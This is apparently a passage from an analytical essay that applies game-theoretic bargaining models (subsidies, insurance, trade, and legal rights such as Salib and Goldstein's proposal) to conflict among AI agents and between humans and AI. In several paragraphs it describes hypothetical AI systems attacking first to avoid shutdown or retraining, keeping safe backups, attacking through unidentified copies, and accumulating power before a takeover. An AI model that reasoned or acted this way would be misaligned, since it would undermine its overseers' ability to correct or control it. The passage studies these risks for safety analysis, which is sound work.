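Without a subsidy, the mediator's best fixed split still leads to a fight 60% of the time, so bystanders would gain from paying the 0.06 subsidy if each fight cost them more than 0.1. But if there are many bystanders, each would rather let the others pay. Fey and Ramsay suggest that one very powerful country could pay to keep the peace between others, and see this as support for the view that a dominant power makes the world more peaceful. A large cloud provider whose customers suffered from every fight might have a similar reason to pay.

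In *External Subsidies and Lasting Peace*, Arena and Pechenkina (2016) find that outside subsidies can produce lasting peace under two conditions, even if the sides remain as uninformed or as unable to trust each other as before. In *Engineering Peace* (2013), a Duck of Minerva blog post about this work, Arena writes that, of the usual alternatives to subsidies, mediators who only provide information tend not to solve the problem that prevents a deal, while armed peacekeepers often succeed but at great cost.

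A subsidy that doesn't fix the underlying problem may have to last as long as the dispute, because W falls back to 0.04 if the payments stop. Agents might also invent disputes to get paid for settling them. Secret attacks make the subsidy more expensive. If the payer detects only half of all fights, an agent that attacks has an even chance of keeping its payment, so the subsidy has to double to 0.12.

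Paying for the damage after a fight has the opposite effect from paying for peace. Meirowitz and colleagues warn that an expectation of help with rebuilding can encourage a challenger to arm and make war more likely. Insurance for AI agents could do the same. If each agent would lose 0.2 in a fight but an insurer covered 80% of the loss, W would fall from 0.4 to 0.08, and with ε = 0.1 the chance of a fight would rise from zero to 60%. An insurer could avoid this by refusing to cover fights that its customer might have started, but it would need to know who started them.

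### Trade and legal rights for AI systems

Two agents that trade with each other lose future profits if they fight. In the $100,000 dispute, each would need about $8,000 of these profits at risk to make A's demand safe. An agent that earned $100 a week from its rival would have that much at risk if it expected the trade to last another 80 weeks. An agent that could easily find another trading partner would have less to lose.

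Political scientists have disagreed about whether, in theory, the prospect of losing trade makes war less likely. *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* (2008) finds that it does when the sides lack information about each other, contrary to a 2001 paper by Gartzke and others. The example here is consistent with the later paper, since W includes any loss of trade that both sides know about. But if only one side depends on the trade, the other can use that to demand better terms, as with a one-sided bond.

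An agent can only trade on its own account or post a bond if it can own something. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Its subject is conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. The law now treats AI systems as property, so a company may shut down or retrain a system that doesn't do what the company wants. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to act before the system does.

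In the model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to fighting each other.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a side that won would no longer have to fear the courts. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing power in exchange for the design of a vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Nobody has to enforce the peace itself, since a side that destroys its trading partner loses the trade.

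Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but more trades aren't always enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000. Trade of a constant value can outweigh an attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade, or about 3% a year if the two sides trade weekly. Trade that grew over time could be worth more.

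Peace also has to be worth enough to overcome mistrust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is valuable, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If the trade is worth 6,000, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same, but that threshold falls to 17% if the trade is worth 10,000. They suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

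The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where Hindus and Muslims with a history of trading with each other have had less conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. None of these studies shows how much trade would restrain AI agents that had little else to lose.

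They also expect AI systems to keep trading with people even after humans are no longer better at any particular task. An AI system short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself, because people don't need those chips to live. If it were short of energy, it might prefer to take the energy that people use. They argue that only an extremely powerful system could ignore both the gains from trade and the risks of attacking. But a safe backup would reduce the risk of being destroyed by humans, even for a system that wasn't especially powerful.

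Trade may restrain two copyable agents less than it restrains an AI system that needs human workers. An agent that captures a working copy of its partner might get the same services without paying for them. An agent could also attack through an unidentified copy while the original keeps trading. A victim that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whom to stop trading with, so the threat of lost trade has little effect.

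Salib and Goldstein don't want AI systems to have every right people have. A right to copy themselves could let them quickly outnumber humans, and if the copies coordinated easily, trade might no longer be enough to keep the peace. A broad right to privacy would make it harder for people to judge how strong the systems were. They also doubt that a right not to be deleted would prevent conflict by itself. Such a right benefits the AI system but burdens its owner, so the system has reason to suspect that people will revoke the right when it becomes inconvenient. Trade is easier to rely on because both sides gain from continuing it.

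They also mention a more drastic way to raise the cost of an attack, a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems tried to take over. They think this might hurt the AI systems much more than it hurt people. Suppose each side is equally likely to win and a fight costs each side 0.02. If the device destroyed chips that would have been worth 0.32 to the AI system after a win, it would add 0.16 to the system's average cost of fighting and bring W to 0.2. But the whole increase falls on the AI system, so people could use the threat to demand up to 0.16 more of the prize. A false alarm could also destroy the chips when no AI system had tried to take over.

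Rights could also postpone a fight and make it worse. An AI system might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become more powerful, and attack once people could no longer threaten it. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk and suggest attaching duties to the rights. AI systems might have to disclose how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or to improve their abilities without human oversight. A system that broke these rules could lose money or its right to trade, but these penalties would deter only systems that have money or value trading.
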